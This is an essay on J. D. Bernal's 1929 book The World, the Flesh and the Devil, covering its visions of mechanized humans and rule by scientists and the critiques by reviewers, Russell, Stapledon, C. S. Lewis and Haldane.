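# Reception and critiques of J. D. Bernal's vision of mechanized humanity

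## What Bernal proposed in 1929, and the objections he raised himself

*The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) is a short book by the crystallographer John Desmond Bernal about what human beings might turn themselves into. Bernal expected some of them to leave the Earth, replace their bodies with machinery and join their brains into shared minds. He thought most people might stay behind, and in the last chapter he worked out how a scientific minority could come to govern them. Readers have argued over the book ever since, often about objections that Bernal had raised himself.

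Bernal (1901–1971) was born in Ireland and learned X-ray crystallography, the study of how atoms are arranged in a crystal from the way it scatters X-rays, under William Bragg in London. He became a lecturer at Cambridge in 1927. Slingsby, Barnes and colleagues (2021), in *John Desmond Bernal*, treat an experiment he did there in 1934 as the start of protein crystallography. His 1929 book was the first he wrote, as he recalled in a 1968 foreword. According to Rose and Rose (1999), in *Red Scientist*, he wrote it "before and while he was becoming a Marxist".

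The London publisher Kegan Paul issued *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* in To-day and To-morrow, a series of short books that C. K. Ogden edited between 1923 and 1931. Each author described the present state of a subject and then guessed at its future, usually about a lifetime ahead. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane opened the series with *Daedalus*, in which he predicted that babies would one day grow in artificial wombs. Bertrand Russell, Vera Brittain and Robert Graves also contributed. Ego Media's online study *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931* counts 110 volumes and calls the genre "speculative nonfiction". Most volumes had classical titles, but Bernal took his from medieval theology, in which the world, the flesh and the devil are the three temptations of the Christian soul. His working title had been "Possibilities". Saunders (2025) reprints the complete text beside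 Haldane's in *The To-day and To-morrow Reader*.

### The three enemies

Bernal uses "the world" to mean physical nature, "the flesh" to mean living things, especially the human body, and "the devil" to mean the mind's own desires and fears. He considers each separately, assuming that progress continues in that field while people otherwise stay as they are, and then combines the results. He calls this procedure arbitrary and admits that a single unforeseen discovery could change the whole course of events.

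Bernal begins with physical nature, where he thinks prediction is safest. He expects chemists to design materials to order, rockets to get people off the planet, and ships with vast metal sails to travel on the pressure of sunlight. The reason to leave is energy, since the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of what the sun gives out, and people who could live on sunlight in open space could become far more numerous. Bernal pictures hollow globes some ten miles across, which the colonists would build mostly from asteroids. Each might hold twenty or thirty thousand people and need about as much government as a hotel. Competition for sunlight and raw material would eventually push some colonists towards other stars, on voyages of hundreds or thousands of years, and their descendants would convert stars into efficient heat engines. Bernal foresees the objection that life in a globe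 would be extremely dull, and he grants that it is valid for people as they are now. He answers that the colonists' interests will have changed, so his plan for the colonies depends on his plan for changing the people in them.

Bernal offers the second plan "rather as a fable", since surgery and biochemistry were too young to show exactly how it would happen. He argues that the body is inefficient, because civilized people live more and more by thinking, yet their limbs consume nine-tenths of the energy in their food. In his view, eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children, could bring out only what the species already contains. Altering the germ cells, Haldane's favorite method, would be slow and still limited to flesh and blood. Bernal therefore turns to surgery. In his fable, an eminent physiologist breaks his neck, or wears out his body, and has to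 choose between his body and his life. Bernal reports that experimenters had already kept a dog's brain alive by supplying it with blood. He reasons that because nerve impulses are electrical, a surgeon could connect a human brain to apparatus that carried messages in and out.

Bernal imagines mechanization starting as a rescue and becoming the normal last stage of life. A person would begin in one of Haldane's artificial wombs, then spend 60 to 120 years in the body, a period Bernal calls "larval", with time for dancing, poetry and love-making. An unpleasant operation and a period of re-education would then produce mechanized man, a brain in fluid inside a short rigid cylinder, with its blood supplied by an artificial heart, lungs and digestive system outside. The eyes look into an optical box that switches between periscopes, telescopes, microscopes and television. Smell and taste become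 chemical tests, if the surgeons can manage it. Jointed appendages like a crustacean's range from delicate manipulators to heavy levers, and other organs work at a great distance and belong to whoever is using them. Such a being might live three hundred years, or perhaps a thousand.

Bernal considers the objection that an unaltered person could do all this with better machines, and he partly concedes it. He grants that a transformed man might at first perform worse than a healthy one, though he would be "better off than a dead man", and that the natural body might serve for a long time yet. But he insists that the natural body must sooner or later hold people back, and he calls normal man "an evolutionary dead end".

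Bernal reasoned that once a surgeon could join a nerve to a circuit, the circuit could join one brain to another, by wire or by radio. Permanently connected brains would form a compound mind and share their feelings and memories. Each would keep some individuality, because the connections within a brain would be denser than those between brains. Older members would add their memories to the shared store before they died, and newer members would replace them, so the compound mind would never die, barring catastrophe. Bernal expected a division of labor and a hierarchy, with some minds looking after how others functioned. Later, synthetic parts would replace the brain cells until none of the original living substance remained, except perhaps as a curiosity. Consciousness might end at that point, in a humanity of scattered atoms that communicated by radiation, perhaps "resolving itself entirely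 into light". Bernal left open whether that would be an end or a beginning.

All of this depends on people wanting it, and Bernal is much less sure about that. He compares the psychology of his day to physics in the time of Aristotle. If psychologists learned to satisfy ordinary appetites completely, people might lose the urge to pursue science and art and settle into a permanent idyll of food, friendship and song. Alternatively, relief from inner conflict might let them live fuller emotional and intellectual lives at the same time, which he thinks is more in line with recent Freudian theory. A third possibility is dimorphism, in which the human race splits into two kinds and only one goes on to alter itself.

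### Rule by scientists and the human zoo

Bernal admits at the start of the last chapter that the whole picture seems unbelievable even where the parts seem plausible. He still gives the scheme, "or something like it", "about an even chance" of coming true. He states these odds before he turns to politics, and they apply to the general transformation of humanity into one or more new species. He gives none for the social arrangements that follow.

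Bernal's argument starts from material abundance. He thought societies had so far existed to feed their members and keep them comfortable. Once rationalized capitalism or Soviet planning has achieved this, which may take centuries, some people may "come to live to think instead of thinking to live". But evolution seldom carries an entire lineage into a new way of life. As Bernal remarks, "more fish remain in the sea than ever came out of it", which leaves open whether everyone will change or only some people.

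Bernal thinks an aristocracy of scientists might split the species, which earlier aristocracies never did because they differed only superficially from other people and did not keep moving ahead. Scientific bodies would first advise governments. As psychology improved, advice would increasingly replace force, until the advisers held the real sovereignty. They would run the world as "an efficient food and comfort machine" and spend the rest of their effort on research. Everyone else, prosperous and busy with the arts and religion, might gladly leave the machinery to them. Psychological and physiological discoveries would allow the rulers to steer the masses into harmless occupations and preserve "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". Bernal argues that the rulers must themselves be scientists. If the existing rulers tried it, the prospect that appalled Russell, they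 would grow inefficient and the intelligent people they had shut out would overthrow them.

Bodily alteration would then make the gap permanent. The scientists, and the technicians and experts who thought like them, would separate from the rest as a class of "perhaps ... ten per cent or so" of the world's population. Bernal presents this as easier than trying to change everybody, which would provoke a struggle. Most people would tolerate the "fanatical but useful people" who distorted their bodies or flew off into space. By the time the majority noticed that "something important and terrifying had happened", they would be unable to stop it.

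Once an authority controlled the size and quality of the population, the matter would become a question of numbers. Bernal describes the result from two points of view. In one, the scientists become a new species and leave humanity behind. In the other, "the humanity that counts" changes together and leaves behind "those too stupid or too stubborn to change". Taking the second view, he suggests that the Earth may not have room for both groups, and that the better organized beings would then be "obliged in self-defence to reduce the numbers of the others" until the others no longer seriously inconvenienced them. He does not say how. In the next sentence he proposes that the altered could instead live in space and leave the Earth to the old mankind. This would remove the motive for killing, but the planet might then become "a human zoo", managed so cleverly that the people in it would not know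 they were there for "observation and experiment".

### What Bernal conceded

Bernal expected readers to feel distaste, especially for the bodily changes, and wrote, "I have felt it myself in imagining them". He took this distaste seriously as a force in history. He argued that the mechanizers had won every contest so far because each change gave more power to those who made it. But a severe crisis in industrial society could still turn the majority against machinery altogether, and he thought this might be closer than people supposed. Aldous Huxley and D. H. Lawrence already seemed to him to be turning away from mechanization, either as true prophets or only as mourners of a lost past. Until events settled the question, he thought, each person had to follow his own desires and accept that an opponent "may be as right as himself".

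Bernal's concession about the mind damages his proposal more. Human minds evolved in human bodies, and he says that even when surgeons are ready to operate, nobody will be able to predict how altering the body will affect the mind. He expects them to operate anyway. The consequences might "wreck the whole organism" or greatly enlarge its powers. In a compound mind, the ego would be impaired and some balance between the single and the joint personality would have to emerge, but he doesn't explain how. He also expects mechanized men to control their feelings at will. He considers this power far too dangerous for present-day people because most would choose permanent ecstasy, but he thinks the man of the future will probably have found that happiness "is not an end of life".

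Bernal also grants that the whole program must look like "a very pointless occupation" from the present. He replies that an educated Athenian might have thought no better of modern civilization. This shows that purposes change, but it gives a reader of 1929 no reason to want this particular change.

Bernal sees two obstacles to the split itself. First, scientists depend on outside labor and recruit from ever wider circles, so they can hardly form a closed caste. Second, apart from their work, they are much like other people and would be as shocked as anyone to hear that they were abandoning the bulk of mankind. While they feel this solidarity, he writes, "dimorphism would be impossible". But he expects both obstacles to weaken with time, while independent funds and nearly self-governing scientific corporations make the split more likely. He thinks ordinary capitalist states would probably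 not let such corporations grow so powerful. In a future Soviet state, safe from attack, he predicts that scientific institutions "would in fact gradually become the government", and schools would teach everyone else to put scientific values above moral and political ones. He has no comparable answer on the psychological effects of the surgery, and he says that the psychology of the completely mechanized being "must remain a mystery".

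### Forecast, recommendation or provocation

Later critics have all had to decide whether to challenge Bernal's accuracy as a forecaster or object to the future he was recommending. The docile masses and the reduced numbers reflect badly on his values if he was recommending them, but not if he was reporting a danger.

Bernal's statements about method support reading his vision as a forecast. He opens by distinguishing "the future of desire and the future of fate", which he says human reason has never learned to separate. He calls desires "the most delusive guides" in prediction and says that a scientist can analyze what is coming only by setting aside any preference among outcomes. The even chance is consistent with this approach, as is his willingness to leave other outcomes open, such as the static idyll and the revolt against machines.

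Yet he does not sound indifferent. "After all, it is brain that counts", he writes of the physiologist with the broken neck, and he speaks of "the useless parts of the body". He calls those who warn humanity to remain in its natural state "very sane reactionaries", and says the state they defend is usually only "the last stage but one in their cultural history". He ends the second-to-last chapter by calling daring, even at the risk of self-destruction, "the essential quality of life". He makes these judgments in his own voice, but the phrase about the humanity that counts is weaker evidence. It belongs to one of two points of view that he sets side by side, and he may be reporting how altered humans would see things.

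Other passages read like teasing. Bernal says that the human zoo "should please both sides", since the scientists get their knowledge and the humanists get the good life on Earth. He observes that scientists feel they are serving humanity whether they invent submarines or depth charges. The tone suited the series, whose contributors speculated "not always entirely seriously", according to SF Encyclopedia's *To-day and To-morrow*. SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D* credits him with showing both the dream and its "nightmarish side". But a joke about the zoo does not turn the detailed engineering of the earlier chapters into satire, and the odds he gave look sincere.

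Bernal set out to write what is best described as a forecast. But he also holds that human desires are becoming "the chief agent of change in the universe". On that view, a prediction that alters what people want may help to bring about what it predicts. He closes the book by asking, without answering, whether people who can now see the future as something their own actions produce will turn away from a prospect that offends their earliest desires, or whether the knowledge of their new powers will be enough to change those desires "into the service of the future".

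## The first reviews and replies, 1929 to 1937

Only three press responses from 1929 are known: a set of headlines, a paragraph in a weekly and one full newspaper notice. No review in the Times Literary Supplement or the New Statesman has turned up, though American and Catholic papers may hold others. Three items are too few to show how readers generally took the book. Still, neither of the two reviewers mentions the rule of scientists or the human zoo, the ideas that most trouble readers today.

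London's Daily Herald published the first response in February 1929, under the headlines "NO MORE SEX!" and "MEN WITH EARS UNDER LUNGS". The historian Patrick McCray quotes these headlines in *Worldly Devils*, but not the article, and calls them hyperbolic. The first is about half right. Bernal gives people at least sixty years in the body, with love-making, before surgery. After that he expects the sexual instincts to be "unrecognizably changed", with part of their force going into research and a much larger part into art. The second headline does not fit his mechanized man, whose ear stays attached to the brain case and whose blood gets its oxygen from a machine outside the case.

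The London weekly The Spectator was kinder in *The Secret of the Atom* (1929), its 19 October review of four popular science books. The unnamed reviewer called Bernal's "a brilliant little book" and expected it to help the To-day and To-morrow series regain its former position, but also suspected that Bernal was writing with "his tongue slightly in his cheek".

One of the other three books seems to have influenced how the reviewer read Bernal. In *The Future of the Earth*, Harold Jeffreys predicted that mankind had nearly a billion years before the cooling sun made the planet uninhabitable, and the reviewer presented Bernal's globes as an escape from that "dying earth". But Bernal's colonists leave to catch more sunlight, and the old mankind can still live on Earth after they go.

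The reviewer did not believe in the brain in an artificial body, and found it less convincing than the Grand Lunar, the huge-brained ruler of the moon in H. G. Wells's novel *The First Men in the Moon*. This is a comment on Bernal's storytelling. The reviewer gave no reason for thinking the operation impossible, and did not challenge Bernal's claim that keeping a dog's brain alive was "three-quarters of the way" to doing the same for a human being.

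### A hostile notice in New Zealand

The Taranaki Daily News, a provincial New Zealand paper, printed a longer and much less friendly notice on 21 December 1929. The text survives in the country's online newspaper archive, Papers Past, as *The Man of the Future*. It has no byline and no credit to another paper, so its origin is uncertain. It may have first appeared in Britain, since New Zealand editors did use copy from London on such subjects. The Manawatu Standard's *Man of the Future* (1929), for example, is an agency report of a lecture in which A. M. Low predicted that people would live on tablets and have ray treatment in their sleep.

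Its writer found the book "briskly dogmatic and provocative" and made several objections. The most searching was that Bernal "has failed to distinguish brain from personality". The writer thought Bernal sometimes noticed this failure, but that observational science gave him no way to deal with it.

Bernal does treat a brain's continued thinking as the patient's survival. To have a brain supplied with the right blood, he says, "is to be alive - to think". That may be true, but it doesn't establish who is thinking. Moving the brain of his injured physiologist into a case takes away the man's face and voice and replaces nearly everything he senses. The example makes this easy to overlook, because the physiologist has already broken his neck and lost the use of most of his body. Nobody would say that the injury made him someone else, so the move looks like one more step of the same kind. Bernal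 admits elsewhere that no one can foresee what such changes will do to a mind. He needed to argue that the person who wakes up in the case is still the physiologist, but he did not.

The problem is harder when the brains are joined. Bernal claims that older members of a compound mind can die "without losing the continuity of the self", and that replacing brain cells with synthetic parts would not interrupt consciousness. Two chapters later he writes that in such a mind "the very existence of the ego would be impaired". If an old member passes its memories to the group and then dies, the group will remember that life. But a diary also preserves a life without keeping its writer alive, and Bernal does not explain why shared memory is different. A defender could say that survival is only the continuation of memories and feelings. Bernal may have believed this, but he never argues for it, and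 he expects the memories to pass over only "almost completely".

So the objection holds, although the remark about science goes too far. Doctors can observe whether an injury or an operation changes a patient's character, but they cannot determine by observation alone whether a greatly changed patient is still the same person.

The Taranaki writer goes on to ask whether the scientist, "as a man", wants any of this. The question matters even if Bernal is only forecasting, because he says himself that every change he predicts must start from "some human psychological motive". The motives he gives are fear of death, which leads the first patients to surgery; the wish to get beyond one's own isolation, which leads people to join their minds; and scientists' curiosity, which he thinks "may be stronger than their humanity". The Taranaki writer speaks throughout of "man" and "we", as though the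 whole species had to choose together. But Bernal expected perhaps one person in ten to change, so the distaste of the other nine does not refute him.

Bernal gives healthy people little incentive to accept the change. He recommends the new existence as "perhaps preferable to complete extinction", which would persuade a dying man but is a weak reason for someone of sixty who still enjoys dancing.

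According to the notice, Bernal overcomes his own disgust only by assuming that future man will have "an increasing power to desire his own grim handiwork". This is slightly unfair, since he ends the book by asking whether desires will change in that way. He also describes how they might change, as people pursue what they want now and "in achieving it we become different; becoming different we desire something new". People would not have to want the brain case from the start. Someone used to spectacles might accept a small implanted organ for detecting radio waves, and after getting used to that might accept further changes.

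This answers the charge that Bernal assumed what he needed, but it raises a worse problem. The same process could lead people to any outcome, even a dreadful one, because it would turn them into people who liked it. Their eventual approval would therefore give no one a reason to begin.

The writer sums up the whole scheme as "The end is negation." In this account, God and the soul go first, then the Earth, the body, the mind and finally consciousness. Some of these losses are not in the book, where most people stay on the Earth. Religion also survives in some form, since Bernal expects psychology to clarify it until it expresses the desire that drives man through the universe "in understanding and hope". A Christian would hardly recognize this as religion, and the writer is right that the soul has no place in it. The mind gains a great deal before it loses anything, since Bernal's complex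 minds would see geological change as movement and take in centuries of past and future as people now take in a second or so.

The last step, in which consciousness turns into light, is different. In reporting it, the notice leaves out Bernal's "perhaps" and his comment that this could be an end or a beginning. But he does contemplate the disappearance of consciousness without asking what would be lost. If nobody remained to experience anything, it is hard to see for whom this could be a beginning.

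The Taranaki writer ends the notice by asking whether people want this more than "the old heaven and the old earth" and, if they do not, whether man is master of his fate. This turns Bernal's opening contrast between desire and fate against him. Bernal had hoped in that opening that a person's desires and the course of events might "grow more and more into harmony". People can reach that harmony by steering events towards what they want or by coming to want what happens. The writer counts only the first as mastery, while Bernal is willing to accept a good deal of the second.

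Bernal admits that he expects people to have little control over their future. Even "the scientists are not masters of the destiny of science", he writes, and their discoveries may push them into positions they would never have chosen. The docile majority would have no control at all. The notice never mentions the last chapter, which would have made the objection about fate much stronger.

### Russell and the rule of experts

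Bernal's reputation at The Spectator did not suffer. In April 1930 the weekly reviewed *The World in 2030* by Lord Birkenhead, a lawyer, Conservative politician and former Lord Chancellor. In *Lord Birkenhead as Prophet* (1930), the reviewer wrote that such a man's views on the future were "of little interest compared to the first-hand knowledge" that Haldane or Bernal could offer. The reviewer found Birkenhead's grasp of science better than expected and thought him weakest on his own subjects, law and politics, which Birkenhead expected to hardly change while science transformed everything else. The reviewer preferred Bernal for his expertise and did not endorse his predictions, but the comparison placed him beside the much better-known Haldane little more than a year after his first book. Bernal also wrote for The Spectator. He contributed to its series on religious orthodoxy, and in July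 1931 he reported on a congress of historians of science in *Science and Society* (1931).

Bertrand Russell considered who would rule, a question the reviewers had passed over. In *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), his answer to Haldane's *Daedalus*, he had already expressed the fear that science would serve "the power of dominant groups" rather than human happiness. Bernal replied to this fear in 1929. Russell treated the question most fully in *The Scientific Outlook* (1931; second edition 1949). He does not name Bernal where he argues that an oligarchy is coming, so the book is better read as a rival account of the same future than as a direct reply.

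Russell argues that scientific technique works best on a large scale, and that large organizations need experts and officials. Many of their decisions, such as how to manage currency and credit, are too technical for voters to judge. Power therefore passes to those who understand how the system works, even where elections continue. Russell expects "oligarchies, not of birth but of opinion" to fight among themselves until one of them governs the world. He grants that its subjects would gain a lot, including an end to war and poverty. But the governing class would interfere more and more in private life and would learn how to make people tolerate it. He does not expect this class to restrain itself, because people capable of such restraint do not rise to power.

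This resembles Bernal's docile masses, but the two men disagree about whether the rulers must be scientists. Bernal thinks they must, because otherwise the intelligent people they excluded would overthrow them. Russell calls a government scientific if it can produce the results it intends, whoever its members are. He points out that Napoleon appointed the great mathematician Laplace and soon had to dismiss him as incompetent. He also thinks that modern weapons make a revolt hopeless without pilots and chemists, so "any prudent Government" will keep them loyal. Russell's argument is better, because Bernal assumes that the rulers would exclude people they depend on and doesn't explain why they would do so.

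Their attitudes also differ. Russell says that the future he foresees agrees "only very partially" with his wishes. He defines wisdom as "a right conception of the ends of life" and insists that science does not supply it. In Russell's view, the schooling in scientific values that Bernal expected would only leave the choice of ends to people whose training had not prepared them to make it.

An unnamed reviewer in The Spectator's *Science and Knowledge* (1931) summarized Russell's elite as bred and educated for power and growing "increasingly arrogant, hard and cruel". The reviewer argued against this as a short-range prediction because no existing method of education or eugenics could produce or preserve such an elite. The reviewer also argued that Marxist theory and communist practice were bound to influence any scientific state in the near future, and that both were "set dead against such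 a class-divided society".

The first argument does little to weaken Bernal's case, since he allowed centuries for his scheme. He also agreed that nobody could yet tell from an infant or an ovum who would become a genius, and in his scheme surgery created the permanent barrier between the classes.

Bernal and Russell both disagreed with the reviewer on the second argument. Bernal thought scientific institutions were most likely to become the government in a secure Soviet state. Russell expected a scientific society to be "just as oligarchic under socialism or communism as under capitalism", and perhaps more so, because a socialist state puts economic and political power in the same hands. The reviewer relied on what communists said they wanted, which is weak evidence against Russell because his argument depends on who understands the system and can act at the crucial moment.

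The reviewer conceded that perhaps neither argument would matter in the long run, and asked who could decide what would seem "desirable or endurable to people a thousand years hence". Bernal had made much the same point with his example of the educated Athenian. The Spectator's reviewer concluded that Russell "was not really prophesying; he was preaching a sermon".

### Stapledon's artificial planets

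The novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon borrowed ideas from Bernal for *Star Maker* (1937), a novel about the history of intelligent life throughout the cosmos. In the novel, rings of artificial worlds surround many of the stars. Stapledon wrote in the preface that Bernal's "fascinating little book" had suggested "certain ideas about artificial planets", and he hoped that Bernal would "not strongly disapprove" of his use of them.

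Later writers have attached great importance to this sentence. According to Times Higher Education's *Ubiquitous thinker with a soft spot for Stalinism*, the book inspired "a myriad of other writers from Olaf Stapledon onwards". In his own acknowledgment, Stapledon credits Bernal only with the artificial planets, not with the brain in a case or the compound mind.

His other fiction comes close to both men's subject, but nothing in the preface connects it with Bernal. *Last and First Men* (1930) follows a long succession of human species. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Stapledon, Olaf*, the Fifth Men move to Venus and a later species is designed to live on Neptune. Designing a species is closer to Haldane's method of altering the germ cells than to Bernal's surgery, and Stapledon's people still live on planets, whereas Bernal wanted them in open space. In *Last Men in London*, a visitor from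 the far future tries to awaken a "Race Mind". Stapledon could have taken the idea of a shared mind from Bernal or arrived at it on his own.

Bernal's compound minds need never die, whereas the last and most highly developed species in Stapledon's *Last and First Men* dies out. Stapledon could admire the engineering without believing that it would save anybody. C. S. Lewis, who soon attacked both Stapledon and Haldane, was less ready to separate that admiration from that belief.

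## Religious and humanist attacks on Bernal's circle, 1938 to 1949

Most of the attacks in these years were on the scientific humanists as a group rather than on Bernal alone. These were British scientists who wanted science to replace religion as a guide to ethics and social life. Haldane (1928), in *Science and Ethics*, told a rationalist audience that after "the collapse of Christianity" they should build a new ethic as well as salvage the Christian virtues. The embryologist C. H. Waddington later looked for an ethic in the direction of evolution. The group's politics varied. According to Tribune's *When Science Met Socialism*, Bernal and Haldane were Communists, the physicist Patrick Blackett supported Labour, and Julian Huxley had no fixed allegiance. They agreed that Britain was wasting its science and that scientists should help decide how society used it.

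### Lewis on power over nature

C. S. Lewis taught English literature at Oxford and defended Christianity in popular books and wartime radio talks. He also wrote three novels about a philologist named Ransom. In *Out of the Silent Planet* (1938), the physicist Weston kidnaps Ransom and takes him to Mars, which Weston hopes to colonize. In *Perelandra* (1943), the devil possesses Weston on Venus. The philosopher John Haldane (2012), in *Scientism and its Challenge to Humanism*, sees aspects of J. B. S. Haldane, as Lewis saw him, in this Weston. The last novel, *That Hideous Strength* (Lewis, 1945), moves the conflict to a small English university town, where the National Institute of Co-ordinated Experiments, or N.I.C.E., is seizing control. Lewis says in the preface that the story has a serious point, which he had already made in his 1943 lectures, *The Abolition of Man*.

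In those lectures Lewis asks who gains when man conquers nature, using the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive as examples. The owners of an aeroplane can refuse to carry other people, or bomb them. Broadcasters can use the wireless for propaganda. People who use contraceptives to decide which children are born have power over a generation that has no say. Lewis concludes that man's power over nature is really a power that some men have over others, "with Nature as its instrument". He thinks this would be true even without abuses, under honest rulers and public ownership.

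Lewis then imagines a generation that could make its descendants whatever it liked, through eugenics and a perfected psychology. Everyone born later would be weaker than people are now, however good their machines, because that generation would have decided in advance how they were to use them. Even within that generation, only a few people, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, would make the decisions. He expects a few hundred of them to rule billions.

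Teachers have always shaped children, but Lewis thinks they used to pass on a morality that they believed bound them too. He calls it the Tao, a Chinese word he uses for the common core of Christian, Jewish, Confucian, Stoic and other ethics. The Conditioners regard this morality as a natural process that they can produce in people or leave out, so they cannot appeal to it when deciding what people should be like. They cannot justify preserving the sense of duty by saying that they have a duty to. Nor can they appeal to the survival of the species, since they also decide whether people will go on caring about posterity. They can only act on what they happen to want, which depends on heredity, digestion and the weather. After conquering nature, they would be acting only on natural impulse, and everyone else would have to live with the results.

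Lewis's argument that some people would gain power over others fits Bernal's account of rule by scientists, in which a tenth of the population steers the rest and may end by keeping them in a human zoo. Lewis's point about descendants fits less well, because Bernal's first mechanized men are adults who choose surgery over death. It applies more directly to Haldane's method of altering the germ cells, which would determine the nature of people not yet born.

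The second half is easier to dispute. Someone who learns why parents love their children does not usually stop loving his own, and a planner who thought kindness was only a feeling could still be reliably kind. Lewis admits that some of the Conditioners' impulses may be benevolent, but he doubts that these would have much influence, or that history offers one example of a man who stepped outside traditional morality, gained power and used it well. This is a guess about history, and a planner could reject it without contradicting himself.

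But Lewis has a much stronger case against people who can change their own feelings, as Bernal expects mechanized men to do. Someone who could switch off his pity or his curiosity would need a reason to keep either, and could appeal only to the feelings he had not yet altered. Bernal relies on curiosity to keep his scientists going, and thinks it may be stronger than their humanity. Lewis lists the urge "to pull to pieces when I am inquisitive" among the impulses that would survive the loss of every value.

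### The Head and the brain-case

In *That Hideous Strength*, the N.I.C.E. keeps alive the head of Alcasan, a scientist guillotined for poisoning his wife. Denim and Tweed, a science blog, quotes Jane Studdock's description of the Head, which she sees in a vision as greenish and dry-mouthed, with "little rubber tubes and bulbs" hanging from the neck.

Filostrato, an Italian professor at the institute, explains the thinking behind it over dinner. He has just had some beech trees cut down. He would rather have metal trees that never drop leaves and mechanical birds that people can switch off. He regards everything organic as dirt. Life has produced mind, he says, and "after that we want no more of it". He wants brains to manage with "less and less body", bodies built directly from chemicals, and reproduction without sex.

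Much of this is in Bernal, who wrote that "it is brain that counts" and expected synthetic parts to replace the last living cells. But Bernal objected to the body as inefficient. Living things did not disgust him, and the distaste he confessed to was for the machinery that would replace them. He allowed everyone at least sixty years of dancing and love-making before mechanization, and he was willing to leave the old mankind on the Earth. His mechanized man also has more senses and limbs than before, whereas the Head is confined to its bracket.

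Lewis's most disturbing suggestion is that the patient has not survived. Filostrato believes he is close to achieving immortality, but Public Discourse points out that he is mistaken. Devils are using the Head to give orders. The Taranaki reviewer had asked in 1929 whether Bernal was confusing the brain with the person, and Lewis turned the same doubt into a horror story. A reader who does not believe in devils can still ask how the surgeons would know who was speaking.

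There is no evidence that Lewis had read Bernal's book. In the preface to *That Hideous Strength* he traces one of its central ideas to conversations with an unnamed scientific colleague. He says he met something similar in Stapledon only later, which also weakens the case for an indirect debt through Stapledon, who had read Bernal. In a letter to Arthur C. Clarke, which A Pilgrim in Narnia's *A Sarcasta-Review of the Ransom Trilogy by J.B.S. Haldane* quotes, Lewis names Stapledon, Haldane's *Possible Worlds* and Waddington's *Science and Ethics* as signs that Weston's outlook was spreading, but he does not name Bernal. A reader's comment on the same page cites Lewis's biographers for another origin, a newspaper report of a German experiment that kept a dog's head alive. Bernal had started from an experiment on a dog's brain, so the two men could have reached their images separately.

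Smilde's *Quotations and Allusions in C. S. Lewis, That Hideous Strength* traces lines spoken by Frost, one of the institute's leaders, to Waddington's book. Its notes on the chapters that introduce Filostrato and the Head do not mention Bernal. Lewis probably saw Bernal's name, because Bernal contributed to the discussion printed in Waddington's volume, but that shows only that Lewis had handled a few pages of Bernal's later writing. On this evidence, the Head parallels Bernal's brain-case, but there is no ground for calling Bernal its source.

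### Haldane's reply and Lewis's unfinished answer

Haldane (1946) replied for the scientists with *Auld Hornie, F.R.S.*, published in the Marxist journal *The Modern Quarterly*. The title uses a Scots nickname for the devil and makes him a Fellow of the Royal Society. Haldane praised Lewis's storytelling and compared him to Dante and Milton, but complained that those two had known the science of their day, while Lewis was wrong about gravity in a spaceship and the air on Mars. He also asked why a severed head supplied with blood should live longer than a normal one. The same question could be put to Bernal, who gave his mechanized man three hundred years or more on the assumption that brain cells would last that long in the right surroundings.

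Haldane also defended his profession. The only decent scientist in the trilogy dies before readers get to know him, and the others hold views ranging from contempt for "natives" to something like Nazism. Haldane wrote that very few notable scientists outside Germany and Italy had become fascists, compared with a much larger share of clergymen, lawyers and writers. He thought scientists were a little more likely than other people to live up to their standards, because their standards were objective. Anyone can find out whether samarium is heavier than lead, but nobody can prove that one poet is better than another. Objective standards may explain why scientists are honest about their findings, but they do not tell scientists what to do with those findings, and Lewis had asked how planners would choose their ends.

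Haldane thought Lewis was claiming that "the application of science to human affairs can only lead to hell". He predicted that the novels would do nothing to discourage atomic bombs and would hinder people who were trying to organize the world's food supply or set standards for healthy housing. Critics always told such people that they were treating human beings as animals. "Of course we are," Haldane answered, adding that the mosquito larvae in his laboratory had a better chance of growing up than human babies in most countries. Lewis did not oppose public health, though Haldane's reply is a good one to anyone who does. Lewis had said in his lectures that traditional morality requires people to be fed and clothed. He objected to planners who would set aside justice and good faith to feed and clothe them.

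Lewis had written elsewhere that a wrong sum can be put right only by going back to find the error. In the essay, Haldane gave a counterexample from his work on mosquito breeding, the equation 7009*x*³ − 7470*x*² − 7801*x* + 516 = 0. He rearranged it to leave a single *x* on the left, guessed that *x* was 0.06, and put that into the right-hand side. He put the result, 0.0629, back in and repeated the process until he reached 0.06261. Later repetitions correct any small slip made along the way. Haldane thought that people solve moral problems in much the same way, for instance when they learn to get on with a colleague.

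He was probably right about colleagues. But his method works because the equation stays the same while the guesses improve. Lewis feared people who could change the equation by altering what they and everyone else counted as a good result. Bernal describes such a process when he says that people change by getting what they want and then want something new.

Haldane said he objected mainly to Lewis's attack on the human species. In his view, Lewis credited God with human virtue and blamed the devil for human evil, so that his characters resembled slugs in an experiment, rewarded with cabbage for turning one way and shocked for turning the other. Haldane believed that people create new possibilities of good and evil in each generation and can improve by their own efforts. He accused Lewis of supporting capitalism. A Martian in the first novel doubts that creatures can rule themselves, and Haldane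 asked whether this meant handing power to the Pope or someone else who claimed divine guidance. He cited the Soviet Union as proof of what people could do unaided, saying that men, not angels, had driven out Mammon there.

Lewis drafted an answer to Haldane but never published it. It first appeared in 1966, after both men had died, and the last page or two of the manuscript are missing. Lewis conceded that his science was weak. He replied to the comparison with slugs that a happy ending suits light fiction and that Haldane had, in words quoted by Smilde, "mistaken the 'poetic justice' of romance for an ethical theorem". He answered Haldane's political charge directly, denying that he wanted government by priests. He was a democrat because he trusted nobody with unchecked power over others, and he thought theocracy the worst form of government for the same reason.

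Lewis also said that he was attacking scientism, a term critics usually use for the belief that science can settle questions of value. He defined it more narrowly, as the belief that the supreme moral end is to perpetuate the species, even if the species is deprived of "pity, of happiness, and of freedom". This definition answers the complaint that he had slandered scientists, and it describes Weston well, but it doesn't quite describe Bernal. Bernal would give up a good deal of freedom and did not consider happiness the purpose of life, but he did not put the survival of the species first. He could contemplate a humanity that dissolved into light and perhaps lost consciousness.

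Haldane never answered the argument about the Conditioners, although he came close in a second essay. In *A Scientist Strikes Back*, which reprints both attacks, he disputes the claim in Lewis's radio talks that calling one morality better than another presupposes an absolute standard. He argues that people can see that one man is taller than another without a perfect height to measure them against. A passerby who finds a man bleeding by the road does not need the example of an ideal surgeon and would do better to think of someone who took the first-aid course he skipped.

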